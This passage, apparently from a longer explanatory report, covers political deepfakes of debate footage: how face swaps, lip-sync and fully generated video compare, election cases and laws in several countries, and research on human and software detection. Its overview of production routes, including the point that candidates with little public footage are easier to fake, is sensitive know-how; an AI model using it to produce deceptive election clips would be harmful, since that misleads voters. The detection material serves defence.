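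*CanonSwap* (2025) describes a system that keeps the face steady without diffusion. It turns each face to one fixed pose, swaps it there and then restores the original movement. On 100 short clips it scored 0.513 for unnatural movement, against 0.773 for SimSwap. In the same test, its lips also matched the sound better than SimSwap's (an error of 7.94 against 8.34), which matters if a clip keeps the debate's original audio. However, it scored only 0.397 for identity in Guo and colleagues' test, and they suggest that it preserves the video so well partly because it changes the face so little.

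### New words without an impersonator

All of these swaps require someone to perform the candidate's new words. Lip-sync instead generates the mouth movements from audio of the speech, and voice cloning can produce that audio without a performer.

The software divides the new audio into short segments and measures which frequencies are strongest in each. One network, or part of a network, converts these measurements into mouth shapes. A generator then draws the mouth to match the angle of the head in each frame, and the software blends it into the footage.

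Training a lip-sync network is easier than training a face-swap network because every genuine video of someone talking contains matched pairs of sounds and mouth movements. The program can hide the mouth, have the network generate it from the sound, and compare the result with the real mouth. *Synthesizing Obama* depended on many hours of Obama's speeches, but by 2020 Mirsky and Lee could list systems that worked from a portrait and an audio clip without training on the person in the portrait.

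Fernando and colleagues consider methods driven by a performer's video more powerful than those driven by audio or text, because video carries more information about expression. With lip-sync, the candidate's eyebrow movements, nods and hand gestures still come from the original answer. A candidate might appear to announce a withdrawal from the race while jabbing a finger, as they did when talking about fuel prices. This mismatch would be harder to notice in short sentences from a calm part of the debate.

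A text-to-video model can generate an entire video from a written description. It starts with noise in every frame and removes it, guided by the description. An image-to-video model also takes a still picture, such as a photograph of a candidate at a podium, and continues from it. Other models take the first and last frames and generate what happens between them. These models generate movement from patterns in their training videos, so the video's maker doesn't need an impersonator.

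A video generator also has to produce everything the camera would have recorded and keep it consistent. Luo and colleagues mention that characters in AI-generated dramas can stop matching their original faces during large movements, in difficult lighting or with exaggerated expressions, and suggest running a face swap over the finished footage to correct this. A fake debate could therefore be both fully generated and face-swapped, with no real performance underneath.

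### The routes compared

| Route | Material needed | What it changes | Typical faults | Suitability for debate footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-decoder autoencoder | Hundreds or thousands of pictures of both people, and training for the pair | The face | Softness, flicker, poor profiles | Workable with long recordings, but slow to prepare |
| CycleGAN | Two unmatched sets of pictures, and training for the pair | The face, sometimes the background | Wrong expressions, flicker, trouble with different face shapes | Best for steady frontal shots; little advantage today |
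| Identity-vector swap | One source picture and a target video | The face | Flicker, generic details, weak profiles | Good for short frontal shots; keeps the old voice |
| Diffusion video swap | One source picture and a target video; more computing power | The face, across many frames | Weaker likeness, altered light or pose, errors that build up | Better for longer clips and moving heads; keeps the old voice |
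| Lip-sync | Video or a picture of the candidate, and new speech | The mouth and nearby skin | Poor timing, odd teeth, gestures that don't fit | Very good for false statements, since the stage is genuine |
| Fully generated video | A description, usually with a picture of the candidate; new speech | The whole scene | Drifting faces, wrong details of the set | Good for an invented event; easy to contradict if the debate was real |

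### What is left for unpaired translation

Training a network on two candidates now looks like the slow way to make a political deepfake. General systems need less material and scored better in the FaceForensics++ test. They still need heavy training, but the developers do it once, at their own expense. LivingSwap took about 14 days to train on eight data-centre processors, and its users don't have to repeat that for each candidate.

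An autoencoder may still suit a patient maker with plenty of footage. Its decoder can learn a candidate's teeth, profile and particular smile from real examples, while a system with one photograph has to guess them. It is harder to find a similar use for CycleGAN. (These are judgements about what the methods can do. They don't show which tools the makers of political clips actually choose.)

### Candidates with little footage

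Dehghani and Saberi (2025), in *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content*, write that a photograph or a short video of a person is now enough to make a deepfake, and that ready-made tools have lowered the skill required. The lower need for data changes little for a president, because hours of video were always available, but it matters more to someone running for a town council. A forger could take the source face from the portrait on the candidate's campaign website, and both the picture and the voice sample for lip-sync from a single recorded answer.

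A fake of a local candidate made from one photograph would probably be a worse likeness than a fake of a president, because one photograph doesn't show how the candidate looks from the side or while laughing. The candidate's friends might notice at once. But many voters in a local race have hardly seen or heard the candidate, so they have little to compare a clip with. There may also be only one recording of the real debate to check it against, or none.

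## Where have faked candidates appeared, and what rules applied?

There seems to be no well-documented case of someone swapping a candidate's face into genuine debate footage and passing the result off to voters as real. The clearest swaps of this kind come from research, such as Guo's still pictures from the 2024 presidential debate. Election fakes are common, but most use a cloned voice, an altered mouth or a fully generated scene.

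The record may well miss some cases. News reports tend to call fakes "AI-generated" or "deepfakes" without naming the technique, and the press would be unlikely to cover a joke face swap that a few hundred people saw during a town-council race. But journalists and rival campaigns watch national debates closely, so a convincing face swap of a candidate in one of those debates would probably have drawn attention.

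There are easier ways to mislead people with debate footage than swapping a face. After the Harris–Trump debate of September 2024, social media posts claimed that Kamala Harris's pearl earrings were hidden earphones. The picture and sound were genuine and only the caption was false, so the posts were cheapfakes, which a law on AI-made content wouldn't cover.

### Fakes built around a debate

The closest thing to a debate face swap in a real campaign showed two foreign leaders rather than a candidate. In 2020 RepresentUs, an American group that campaigns against political corruption, made two advertisements in which Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un tell Americans that their democracy is collapsing on its own. The group filmed actors, and a deepfake artist put the leaders' faces on them, much as Agarwal and colleagues did with comedians. The advertisements ended with a disclosure that the footage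 was not real.

RepresentUs planned to show its face-swap advertisements on television in Washington around the first Trump–Biden debate, on 29 September 2020. The stations dropped them at the last moment, so the group released them online. The advertisements used no footage from the debate. The early state laws on election deepfakes, in Texas and California, did not apply in Washington.

In October 2025 John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, held a debate of about forty minutes against an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, who had declined to debate him. The AI version answered in a synthetic voice, and Reid's side said the answers drew on her public statements. Hashmi's campaign criticised the stunt, and she won the election in November.

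Reid's audience knew that Hashmi wasn't there, because the event was meant to highlight her absence. But short extracts could mislead people who hadn't seen the whole event, since a thirty-second clip of the synthetic Hashmi giving a weak answer would leave out the introduction. Even when an answer was assembled from her website, Hashmi had never given it in response to that question.

The Irish case of the same month was a plain attempt to deceive. Days before the presidential election, around the time of the final television debate, a Facebook video imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. It used the likenesses of real RTÉ journalists to report that Catherine Connolly, the left-wing candidate, was withdrawing, and it showed Connolly apparently telling her supporters so. It is not known how the video was made. It may combine altered footage of real people with cloned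 voices, or a model may have generated all of it.

Like the false Kimmel monologues, the fake video relied on a familiar setting. Its claim could also have affected the vote directly, because supporters who believed it might have stayed at home. Connolly called the video a disgraceful attempt to mislead voters. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed it only after it had circulated for hours. Connolly won by a wide margin.

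Ireland's media regulator contacted Meta about its duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. That law makes the largest platforms assess and reduce risks to elections, but it doesn't ban deepfakes or say how quickly one must come down. The EU has a more specific rule in its AI Act, which makes people and organisations that use AI to produce a deepfake disclose that the content is artificial. The Act's timetable starts that duty on 2 August 2026, about nine months after the Irish vote. (A separate duty, on the companies that build the generators, is to put machine-readable marks in the output. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time for that one.)

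The labelling duty has limits that matter for debate clips. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or altered content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A swap between two famous candidates might not meet that test if the hair and voice don't match the face. Evidently satirical work needs only a disclosure that doesn't spoil it. The duty also doesn't apply to people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes. It should therefore work better on parties, agencies and broadcasters, which can be easily identified, than on an anonymous hoaxer like the one behind the Connolly video.

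### Talarico's old posts in a new video

In the United States, the best-known fakes of 2026 came from the parties. In one video, James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, appears to look into the camera and call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. Talarico never filmed the video. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm, made it using a computer-altered Talarico, who recites social media posts that Talarico wrote years ago. An easily missed label in the lower right-hand corner reads "AI-generated". It is unclear from the report whether the makers animated existing footage or generated the whole picture, but the report doesn't describe a face swap.

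The committee had made a similar video in October 2025. It showed Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, speaking a sentence about the government shutdown that he had really given to a news outlet. When critics objected, the committee's communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, replied that AI was not going away and that campaigns would lose if they took offense instead of adapting. A better argument for the videos is that both politicians were responsible for the words, and campaigns have long had actors read out an opponent's embarrassing statements.

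An actor's reading, though, isn't presented as a recording of the candidate. Talarico wrote his posts at particular times and in particular contexts, but the Texas video shows him appearing to say them now, with a face and tone of voice added. When a voice whispers "white men," the fake Talarico responds, "So true. So true." Viewers can't tell from the video which words come from his posts and which were added.

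Other advertisers invented the words as well. Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, ran an ad in which a fake Talarico draws in a Bible with a crayon and says that God was non-binary. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) describes a six-figure campaign by a Republican group, Citizens for Sanity, in which a fake Talarico wears a dress and sings a fifteen-second parody of "Favorite Things". According to Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026), Talarico told NBC that such videos were misleading, that their makers were "lying about a candidate in this race", and that he had tried as a state legislator to ban them.

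Texas does have a law on the subject, and in 2019 it was the first state to pass one. Publishing a deepfake video within thirty days of an election is a crime there if the maker intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. But the law covers only videos made with intent to deceive, so the makers of a singing parody can answer that nobody was supposed to believe it. The thirty days also leave out most of a campaign. The Senate committee's video was already in circulation in May, more than five months before the vote. (South Korea bans election deepfakes for ninety days.)

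A 2025 Texas bill would have added a disclosure requirement for political ads that use AI or substantially alter real images. It passed the state House but never became law (Texas Tribune, 2026). In June 2026, Axios reported that some campaigns disclosed their use of AI voluntarily (*An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections*, 2026).

Talarico won the seat. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) counts him among the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. We can't tell from his win alone whether the ads cost him votes.

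### Labels on the midterm ads

Solender collected cases from six states in October 2026. The descriptions suggest most of the scenes are fully generated, but the reports don't name the tools. They don't describe any of the ads as a face swap or as altered debate footage.

| Race | What the ad shows | Label | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, Senate | Jon Ossoff (Democrat) having beauty treatments | None | Ossoff said that the ad should come down immediately |
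| Michigan, Senate | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) in an invented family photo, and playing a board game with a "Death to America" card | Written and spoken | The makers said that his own statements and documented records supported it |
| New York, governor | Kathy Hochul (Democrat) at an upscale dinner, and outside a police station while a man offers her crack | An on-screen line says that the makers "asked AI" for a truthful Hochul ad | No reply in Solender's account |
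| Pennsylvania, governor | Josh Shapiro (Democrat) talking about taxes, abortion and data centres | The false Shapiro says that AI made the ad | His spokesperson called it cheap and dishonest |
| Texas, Senate | Talarico defacing a Bible | Not reported | Talarico called such videos misleading |
| Kentucky, 6th district | Zach Dembo (Democrat), in one scene staring into the camera | Not reported | Dembo said that he had expected lies about his record but not about his appearance |

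The Michigan ad has the fullest label and arguably the most damaging content. Front Line Action, the political committee that paid for it, disclosed in writing and aloud that AI had made all or part of it. Viewers can tell from this that nobody photographed the board game, but not which of the beliefs on the cards El-Sayed holds, if any. In defending the ad, the committee implied that the scene is true in substance.

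In Pennsylvania, the candidate Stacy Garrity's ad makes its disclosure part of the attack on Shapiro. The fake Shapiro tells viewers the video is artificial by thanking "big, beautiful data centers" for making it possible, then talks about the political contributions he received from them.

The US Communications Act forbids stations to censor an ad placed by a legally qualified candidate, even if it is false, but stations may refuse ads from outside groups. The Georgia ads came from the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with a candidate), so a station could have turned them down. It would have had to run the same pictures if Ossoff's opponent had bought the time and appeared in the ad. These rules don't cover videos that campaigns post on X.

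*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, in which 95% of likely voters found it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, and 84% objected to a campaign generating a voice that sounds like its own candidate. However, people often disapprove of negative advertising in surveys too, and campaigns continue to buy it.

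### Counting the ads

The most careful public count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University that tracks political advertising. It published its first figures in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* in May 2026 and updated them twice before the election.

| Period | Ads | Spending | With an AI disclaimer | Republican or conservative | Democratic or liberal |
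|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% | 18% |
| To early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% | 80% | 11% |
| To 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% | 81% | 12% |

The percentages are shares of the number of ads. The Republican share of spending was 83% in September and 88% in October, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). For the whole 2024 cycle, the project had found less than $50,000 in spending.

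These figures cover all ads that the project knows to contain AI-made material, not just those with face swaps or other deepfakes of candidates. Rogelberg notes that AI may only have replaced stock footage, such as a handshake. The project counts such an ad the same way as one with a wholly fictional Talarico. Each adds one to the total, and the project counts the full cost of showing it.

On the other hand, the figures understate AI use. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), an ad is listed if it carries a disclaimer, if news media or the ad-tracking company AdImpact report that it contains AI material, or if the project's coders notice something and its team confirms it. These checks can miss unlabeled ads with well-made generated backgrounds. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, gave an example of an ad they do catch,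 from the race for governor of Maine, in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash.

The method also affects the share of ads with labels. In May the coders had only just started their own search, so the list depended heavily on disclaimers and news reports, and any ad with a disclaimer qualified. By September they were looking for AI visuals themselves and could add more unlabelled ads, so some of the fall from 48% to 31% may come from better searching. The later fall to 27% is harder to explain this way. If all the earlier ads stayed on the list, the number with labels rose from about 51 to about 59 while the total grew by 56, so only about one in seven of the new ads had a label.

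Something similar could exaggerate the gap between the parties. A fake of an opponent is easier to notice and more likely to make news than a generated crowd behind a friendly candidate. If Democrats used AI mostly to make their own candidates look good, the project would miss more of their ads. But it would have to miss a great many to close a gap of 81% to 12%, and other evidence also suggests the gap is real. Greenwood reports that more Republican than Democratic consultants say they use AI every day. Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to accept such ads because leaders like Trump openly support the AI industry.

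That may also help explain the timing. The tools already existed in 2024, but PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns were still wary of generative AI because they feared a backlash from the press and the public. Isabel Linzer, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI pictures was "a really normalizing force".

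The $137 million spent on AI ads was about 2% of the campaign's total ad spending. That total passed $7 billion in late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026).

### The $187 million figure

After the election, a higher spending figure circulated. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The article is a two-sentence summary on Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, and it credits the journalist Loreben Tuquero at Poynter, the institute that owns PolitiFact.

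The number probably comes from a later Wesleyan count. Dividing $187 million by the project's upper limit of $50,000 for 2024 gives 3,740, which fits "more than 3,000 times". A rise of $50 million in the last weeks before an election is also plausible, given the rise of $57 million between early September and 11 October. But Deck doesn't name the project, so the link is an inference.

The 90% looks more like a share of spending than of ads. On 11 October, about 42 of the 220 ads came from sponsors who weren't Republican. For those 42 to be only a tenth of all ads, the total would have to reach about 420, which would mean some 200 new ads in just over three weeks, all from Republican sponsors. The Republican share of spending was already 88%, so it had to rise only slightly to reach 90%. Until someone publishes the full count, $137 million on 220 ads is the more reliable figure.

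### Cloned voices and the California rulings

Several of the fakes that led to official action contained no faked images. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. The recording was harder to rebut because it appeared during the legal quiet period before the vote, when the media may not carry campaign material so that voters have time to think.

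In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to skip the state's primary and save their votes for November. Days later, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in such calls (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*). The commission also fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025. The ban covers only telephone calls, so it would not apply to the same audio in an online video.

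California tried to go further, but the courts blocked most of the attempt. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", took a Harris campaign ad and added a cloned voice in which Harris calls herself the ultimate diversity hire. He labelled it a parody. Elon Musk shared it without that label on X, where it got well over 100 million views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed three laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, the same day.

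One law, AB 2839, let candidates and others sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly distributed materially deceptive content about a candidate in the 120 days before an election. It allowed parody only with a disclaimer in letters as large as the largest text on screen. On Kohls's video, such a disclaimer would have left no room for the picture. Another law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content that users reported.

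Federal district judge John Mendez suspended nearly all of AB 2839 in October 2024. He accepted that deepfakes can do harm but called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" because it also restricted satire and criticism that the First Amendment protects. He reasoned that false political statements keep that protection even when made with a computer, and that candidates can answer them with more speech. In August 2025 he struck down both laws, AB 2839 for violating the First Amendment and AB 2655 for conflicting with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

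A trial court in California decided *Kohls v. Bonta*, so judges in other states don't have to follow it. The decision also leaves room for narrower rules. The third California law, AB 2355, requires political committees to say when they have used AI in an ad, and it was not part of the case. A short label on paid advertising restricts much less speech than a ban on deceptive videos by anyone. But AB 2355 wouldn't have applied to Kohls, a private person with a YouTube channel.

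The ruling suggests that a law covering debate face swaps would have to define the harmful cases much more precisely. A clip that puts one candidate's face on the other might be a joke about how alike the two parties are. The state could justify restricting the same clip far more easily if it also had a cloned voice and a false announcement that polling stations had closed.

### Thirty-odd state laws and no federal one

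Tuquero counted 16 states that had passed laws on AI in elections by the end of 2024. In October 2026, Solender counted four states that prohibit certain political deepfakes and 27 more that require some form of disclosure. Greenwood wrote in the same week that 30 states require a disclaimer. The small difference may depend on how one counts a law that forbids a deepfake unless it has a label.

Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, connect this patchwork of state rules with the large number of ads that carry no disclosure. Georgia has no rule, so the Ossoff ads could run unlabelled. But states without rules can't account for all the missing labels, since about three in four ads had none while well over half of the states required one in some circumstances. Some of the laws apply only close to the vote or only to deceptive depictions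 of a candidate, so a generated handshake may not need a label. Advertisers may also have ignored the rules, but the published counts don't separate legal omissions from illegal ones.

No federal law specifically covers AI in political ads. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, considered writing a rule but decided against it in September 2024. It said an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology someone uses. That ban covers only candidates or their agents who pretend to speak for an opponent's campaign in a damaging way, and people who pretend to raise money for a candidate. An ad that discloses who paid for it and shows a faked Talarico doesn't clearly fall into either category.

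The *AI Ads Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would amend the statute to specify that this same ban includes misrepresentation through AI-generated content. It would remove doubt about cases such as a fake video in which a candidate asks for donations. It seems less useful against the attack ads of 2026, whose sponsors mostly used their own names. Democrats said before the midterms that they would try to make disclosure compulsory if they took control of Congress, according to Axios.

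### When the candidate agrees

American law mainly protects the person in the picture, so that person's consent would settle most of the American complaints. Some political deepfakes are made with consent. On the eve of the Delhi state election in February 2020, the Bharatiya Janata Party circulated videos in which Manoj Tiwari, its Delhi leader, criticised the local government in English and in Haryanvi, a language of northern India. He had recorded the message in Hindi. A voice artist spoke the Haryanvi version, and lip-sync software matched Tiwari's mouth to it. The video carried no label, and the party said it reached about 15 million people through 5,800 WhatsApp groups.

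The deepfake of Tiwari could lead Haryanvi-speaking voters to believe that he spoke their language, which is useful to a politician, even though it attributed no false opinions to him.

In February 2024, Brazil's electoral court, which writes the detailed campaign rules and judges breaches of them, banned synthetic audio and video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies even if the person has given permission, and a candidate who breaks it can lose the right to stand or, if elected, lose office. Campaign advertising may use other AI material if it is labelled. The court ruled on the subject again in September 2026, during the next general-election campaign, so the 2024 text alone doesn't settle how the ban applies.

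The word "replaces" in Brazil's 2024 text describes a face swap almost exactly. A Brazilian campaign that put its opponent's face into debate footage would fall under that text even if the clip was labeled or nobody believed it. In Texas, the same campaign could argue that it never meant to deceive, and it wouldn't need that argument if the clip came out more than thirty days before the vote.

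## How can a suspect debate clip be checked?

Brazil's ban and the Texas law both depend on someone showing that a clip is fake. For a debate clip, this can be as simple as comparing it with the same minute of the broadcast. But most people will see the clip on a phone and can judge it only by how it looks and sounds.

### What viewers notice

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants, reported in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*. They started with 32 speeches attributed to Donald Trump and Joe Biden, lasting 21 seconds on average. Half were genuine, and for the others the researchers wrote a script, had a voice actor read it, and used lip-sync software to fit real footage of the politician to the new words.

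In the first experiment, 501 people judged the speeches in different forms, knowing that half of them were fake:

| Form | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% |
| Silent video | 64% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% |
| Audio | 81% |
| Video with sound | 86% |

Here, video made the lie easier to catch than text did, although people often assume video makes a lie more convincing. With a transcript, people could only judge whether Trump or Biden would say such a thing, while a recording also let them notice a wrong voice or a strange mouth.

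Better fakes narrowed the gap in the second experiment, where 302 people caught 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice but only 72% of those with a cloned voice. The fake that fooled the most people used a clone of Trump's voice to make him say he had phenomenal respect for women.

All these people knew they were looking for fakes. In the last experiment, 200 people watched, heard or read the speeches and simply wrote down what came to mind. They expressed suspicion about 32% of the fake videos and 6% of the genuine ones. Some may have had doubts they didn't write down, but this experiment is closer to how people come across a clip on social media.

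Another experiment, relevant to face swaps made with an impersonator, paired genuine footage of a politician with either the politician's own voice or an actor's. People recognised the actor about 85% of the time from sound alone, but only about 75% when they could also see the politician. A convincing face seems to make an imitated voice somewhat more believable.

However, nearly all of the fakes were lip-syncs of a politician facing the camera, and newer generators produce the whole scene. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed viewers silent five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. Viewers caught 52.6% of the fully generated clips and recognised 76.0% of the genuine ones. The researchers call the first figure near chance, which slightly understates the viewers' ability, because they weren't just guessing: they called only 24%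 of the genuine clips fake.

In the same study, viewers caught 74.5% of the fakes from an older collection of face swaps and talking faces. Face swaps of that kind seem easier to spot than fully generated video, though the collection doesn't represent the best systems of 2026.

In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) got a worse result with 87 people and non-political clips. The participants recognised 43% of the videos generated from text as AI-made, but also mistook 36% of the genuine footage for AI.

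### Traces in the picture and the sound

Detection software gives each clip a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a clip counts as fake. To compare detectors without fixing that threshold, researchers use AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine clip. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that scores clips at random has an AUC of 0.5.

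In a face swap, one obvious place to look is the edge where the new face meets the old frame. The *Face X-ray* paper trains a network to draw that edge. The correct drawing comes from the blending mask *M*:

edge = 4 × *M* × (1 − *M*)

The result is 0 in the middle of the face, where the mask is 1, and on the ear, where the mask is 0. It is 0.75 where the mask is 0.25, and it reaches 1 where the two pictures contribute equally. A blended face therefore gives a bright outline, and an untouched photograph gives a black picture. The network learns from blends of genuine faces, so it doesn't depend on the faults of any particular face-swapping program. But a fully generated video contains no pasted face, so there is no blending outline for the network to detect.

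Agarwal and colleagues describe another method, which estimates the direction of the head twice, once from the whole face and once from only the central part that a swap might have replaced. If the two estimates disagree, the centre may have come from another picture. This method works on face swaps but not on lip-sync or reenactment.

Such traces can disappear quickly. Early face swaps hardly blinked because the training pictures rarely showed closed eyes, and researchers built a detector that looked for this lack of blinking. Soon after they published it, newer programs produced faces that blinked.

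Some detectors look at changes over time, such as flicker between frames. Ranka, Surana and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Implications of Deepfakes for Election Integrity*, write that models combining time and image features have proved more accurate than those using image features alone. In Shykula and colleagues' test, the two detectors that track changes over time did better than all seven single-frame detectors on the older face swaps and talking faces, with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.92. On the new fully generated clips they scored only 0.50 and 0.63, probably because newer generators produce many frames together, which leaves less flicker to find.

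Viewers can check for lip-sync manipulation by comparing the speaker's mouth with the sound. The lips have to close for *m*, *b* and *p*, so a mouth that stays open through "ember" is suspicious. But dubbing causes the same mismatch without any deepfake, and a plain face swap that keeps the debate's soundtrack may pass the test.

### Models of individual politicians

In 2019, Agarwal, Farid and colleagues modelled how a particular politician moves, so that software could check whether the person in a clip moves like the politician whose face appears. Obama, for example, tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns, according to *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes*.

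The method starts with software that tracks the face and measures 20 features in every frame. Sixteen are movements of facial muscles, such as raising the inner eyebrows or pulling up the corners of the lips. Two are head rotations (nodding and tilting sideways), and two are the width and height of the mouth opening. The researchers left out side-to-side head turns because they depend on whether someone is speaking to one person or to a crowd. They also left out blinking because it wasn't distinctive enough.

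The software then calculates how closely each pair of measurements moves together, using the standard correlation formula:

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √( Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)² )

Here *x* and *y* are the two measurements in each frame, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over the clip. The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a politician raises their head by 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees in four frames and smiles with strengths of 1, 3, 2 and 4. The top line of the formula is 4 and the bottom line is 5, so *r* = 0.8. If an impersonator raises their head in the same way but smiles with strengths of 3, 1, 4 and 2, the top line is 0, so *r* = 0.

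Twenty measurements form 190 pairs, so each ten-second clip becomes a list of 190 correlations. A program called a one-class support vector machine then learns a boundary around the lists from genuine clips of one politician. It classifies a new clip as fake if its list falls outside that boundary, and as genuine otherwise. Training needs no fakes, which is an advantage because the methods for making them keep changing.

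The approach suits face swaps because the movements belong to somebody else. The researchers tested it on their swaps with comic impersonators, which is fairly demanding, since a good comedian already copies some of the politician's mannerisms. These are the results for ten-second clips:

| Politician | AUC | Genuine clips accepted if 5% of face swaps get through | Genuine clips accepted if 1% get through |
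|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 0.95 | 81% | 61% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.95 | 77% | 48% |
| Bernie Sanders | 0.96 | 84% | 58% |
| Donald Trump | 0.90 | 60% | 31% |
| Elizabeth Warren | 0.98 | 91% | 86% |

Despite the high AUCs, a setting strict enough to stop 99% of the face swaps of Trump would also reject more than two thirds of his genuine clips (last column). Longer recordings are much easier to classify. When the software judged whole passages of Obama speaking by the median score of their ten-second clips, it accepted 96% of the genuine passages at the strictest setting. With only two seconds of video, the average AUC for Obama fell to 0.80.

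Lip-sync was the hardest kind of fake to detect, with an AUC of 0.83 for ten-second clips of Obama, because it leaves most of his own movements in place. Cutting the 190 correlations to the 29 most useful ones raised this to 0.95. (The researchers chose the 29 with the help of a sample that included all the types of fake in the test, so the improvement may be smaller for a type that nobody has seen before.)

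Compression hardly affected the method, which relies on movements, such as nods, that remain visible in a blurry picture. After the researchers saved the videos again at much lower quality, the AUC for face swaps of Obama stayed at 0.93 with the 29 correlations.

The context of the video mattered more. The Obama model was trained mainly on his weekly addresses, but it worked well on other videos in which he spoke to the camera, including one from a presidential debate, with an average AUC of 0.91. The AUC fell to 0.61 on interviews in which he looked at the interviewer or paused and looked down. Adding such interviews to the training material raised the AUC to 0.82.

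A debate falls between these cases, because candidates speak to the camera in one sentence and turn on their opponent in the next. A campaign that wanted this protection should probably train the model on earlier debates as well as speeches. But Agarwal and colleagues used passages in which the politician talks throughout and no other face is visible. Their results therefore don't extend to silent reaction shots, and software would have to crop a split screen to a single face first.

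In *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Appearance and Behavior*, Agarwal, El-Gaaly and colleagues (2020) added face recognition to a model of movements. The combination is well suited to detecting face swaps, since the face should match one person and the movements another. The Zelenskyy model adds gestures, which a swap also leaves unchanged.

All these models need footage of the particular person. The 2019 models used between two and twelve hours of selected speech per politician, far more than most town council candidates will ever record. *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025) proposes a method that looks for unnatural patterns in the face and needs no reference footage, so it would suit such candidates better.

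### From the laboratory to social media

Detectors often do very well on the collections that researchers built to test them. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tried them on material that people had actually doubted. They gathered 45 hours of video, along with audio and images, from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that journalists used during 2024. Three open-source video detectors, which had scored AUCs of 0.96, 0.95 and 0.87 on their original test collections, scored 0.63, 0.51 and 0.50. (The paper describes the average drop for video as 50%, but these three scores fall by about 41% on average.)

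The best commercial video detector was right 78% of the time. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts reach at least 90%, because their own labellers disagreed on fewer than one item in ten, but two analysts can agree on a wrong answer. The clips were also harder than average, since people tended to submit ones they couldn't judge themselves.

In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues looked only at politics, using 173 videos from a database of incidents on social media. In *CivicBench* (2026), Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues generated 10,800 clips of invented politicians in scenes such as speeches, rallies and debates, and compared them with 2,632 genuine political clips.

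| Test | Fakes | AUC of existing video detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Fakes of many kinds from 2024 | Open-source 0.50 to 0.63; best commercial 0.79 |
| Lin and colleagues | Political fakes from 2018 to 2025 | Best academic 0.74; best commercial 0.78; best chatbot 0.85 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Fully generated speakers | 0.44 to 0.70 |
| Cakiroglu and colleagues | Fully generated political scenes | 0.45 to 0.78 |

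ChatGPT with GPT-5, in the second row, may lead because it can search the web, not because it detects more in the picture. Lin and colleagues explain that paid chatbots have web access, and the team had chosen only videos that outside sources had already verified. On the morning after a debate, a search would not find a fact-check because none would have been published yet.

Their test also shows that an accuracy figure can mean little on its own. The best of the three commercial tools was right 77.3% of the time, but a program that called every video fake would have scored higher, because about 81.5% of the videos were fake.

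Cakiroglu and colleagues trained a new detector that reached an AUC of 0.94 on their clips, so software can detect at least some political deepfakes. But their genuine footage contains no debates, because broadcasters hold the copyright in most of them. The detector could perform differently on a genuine debate.

#### Why the scores fall

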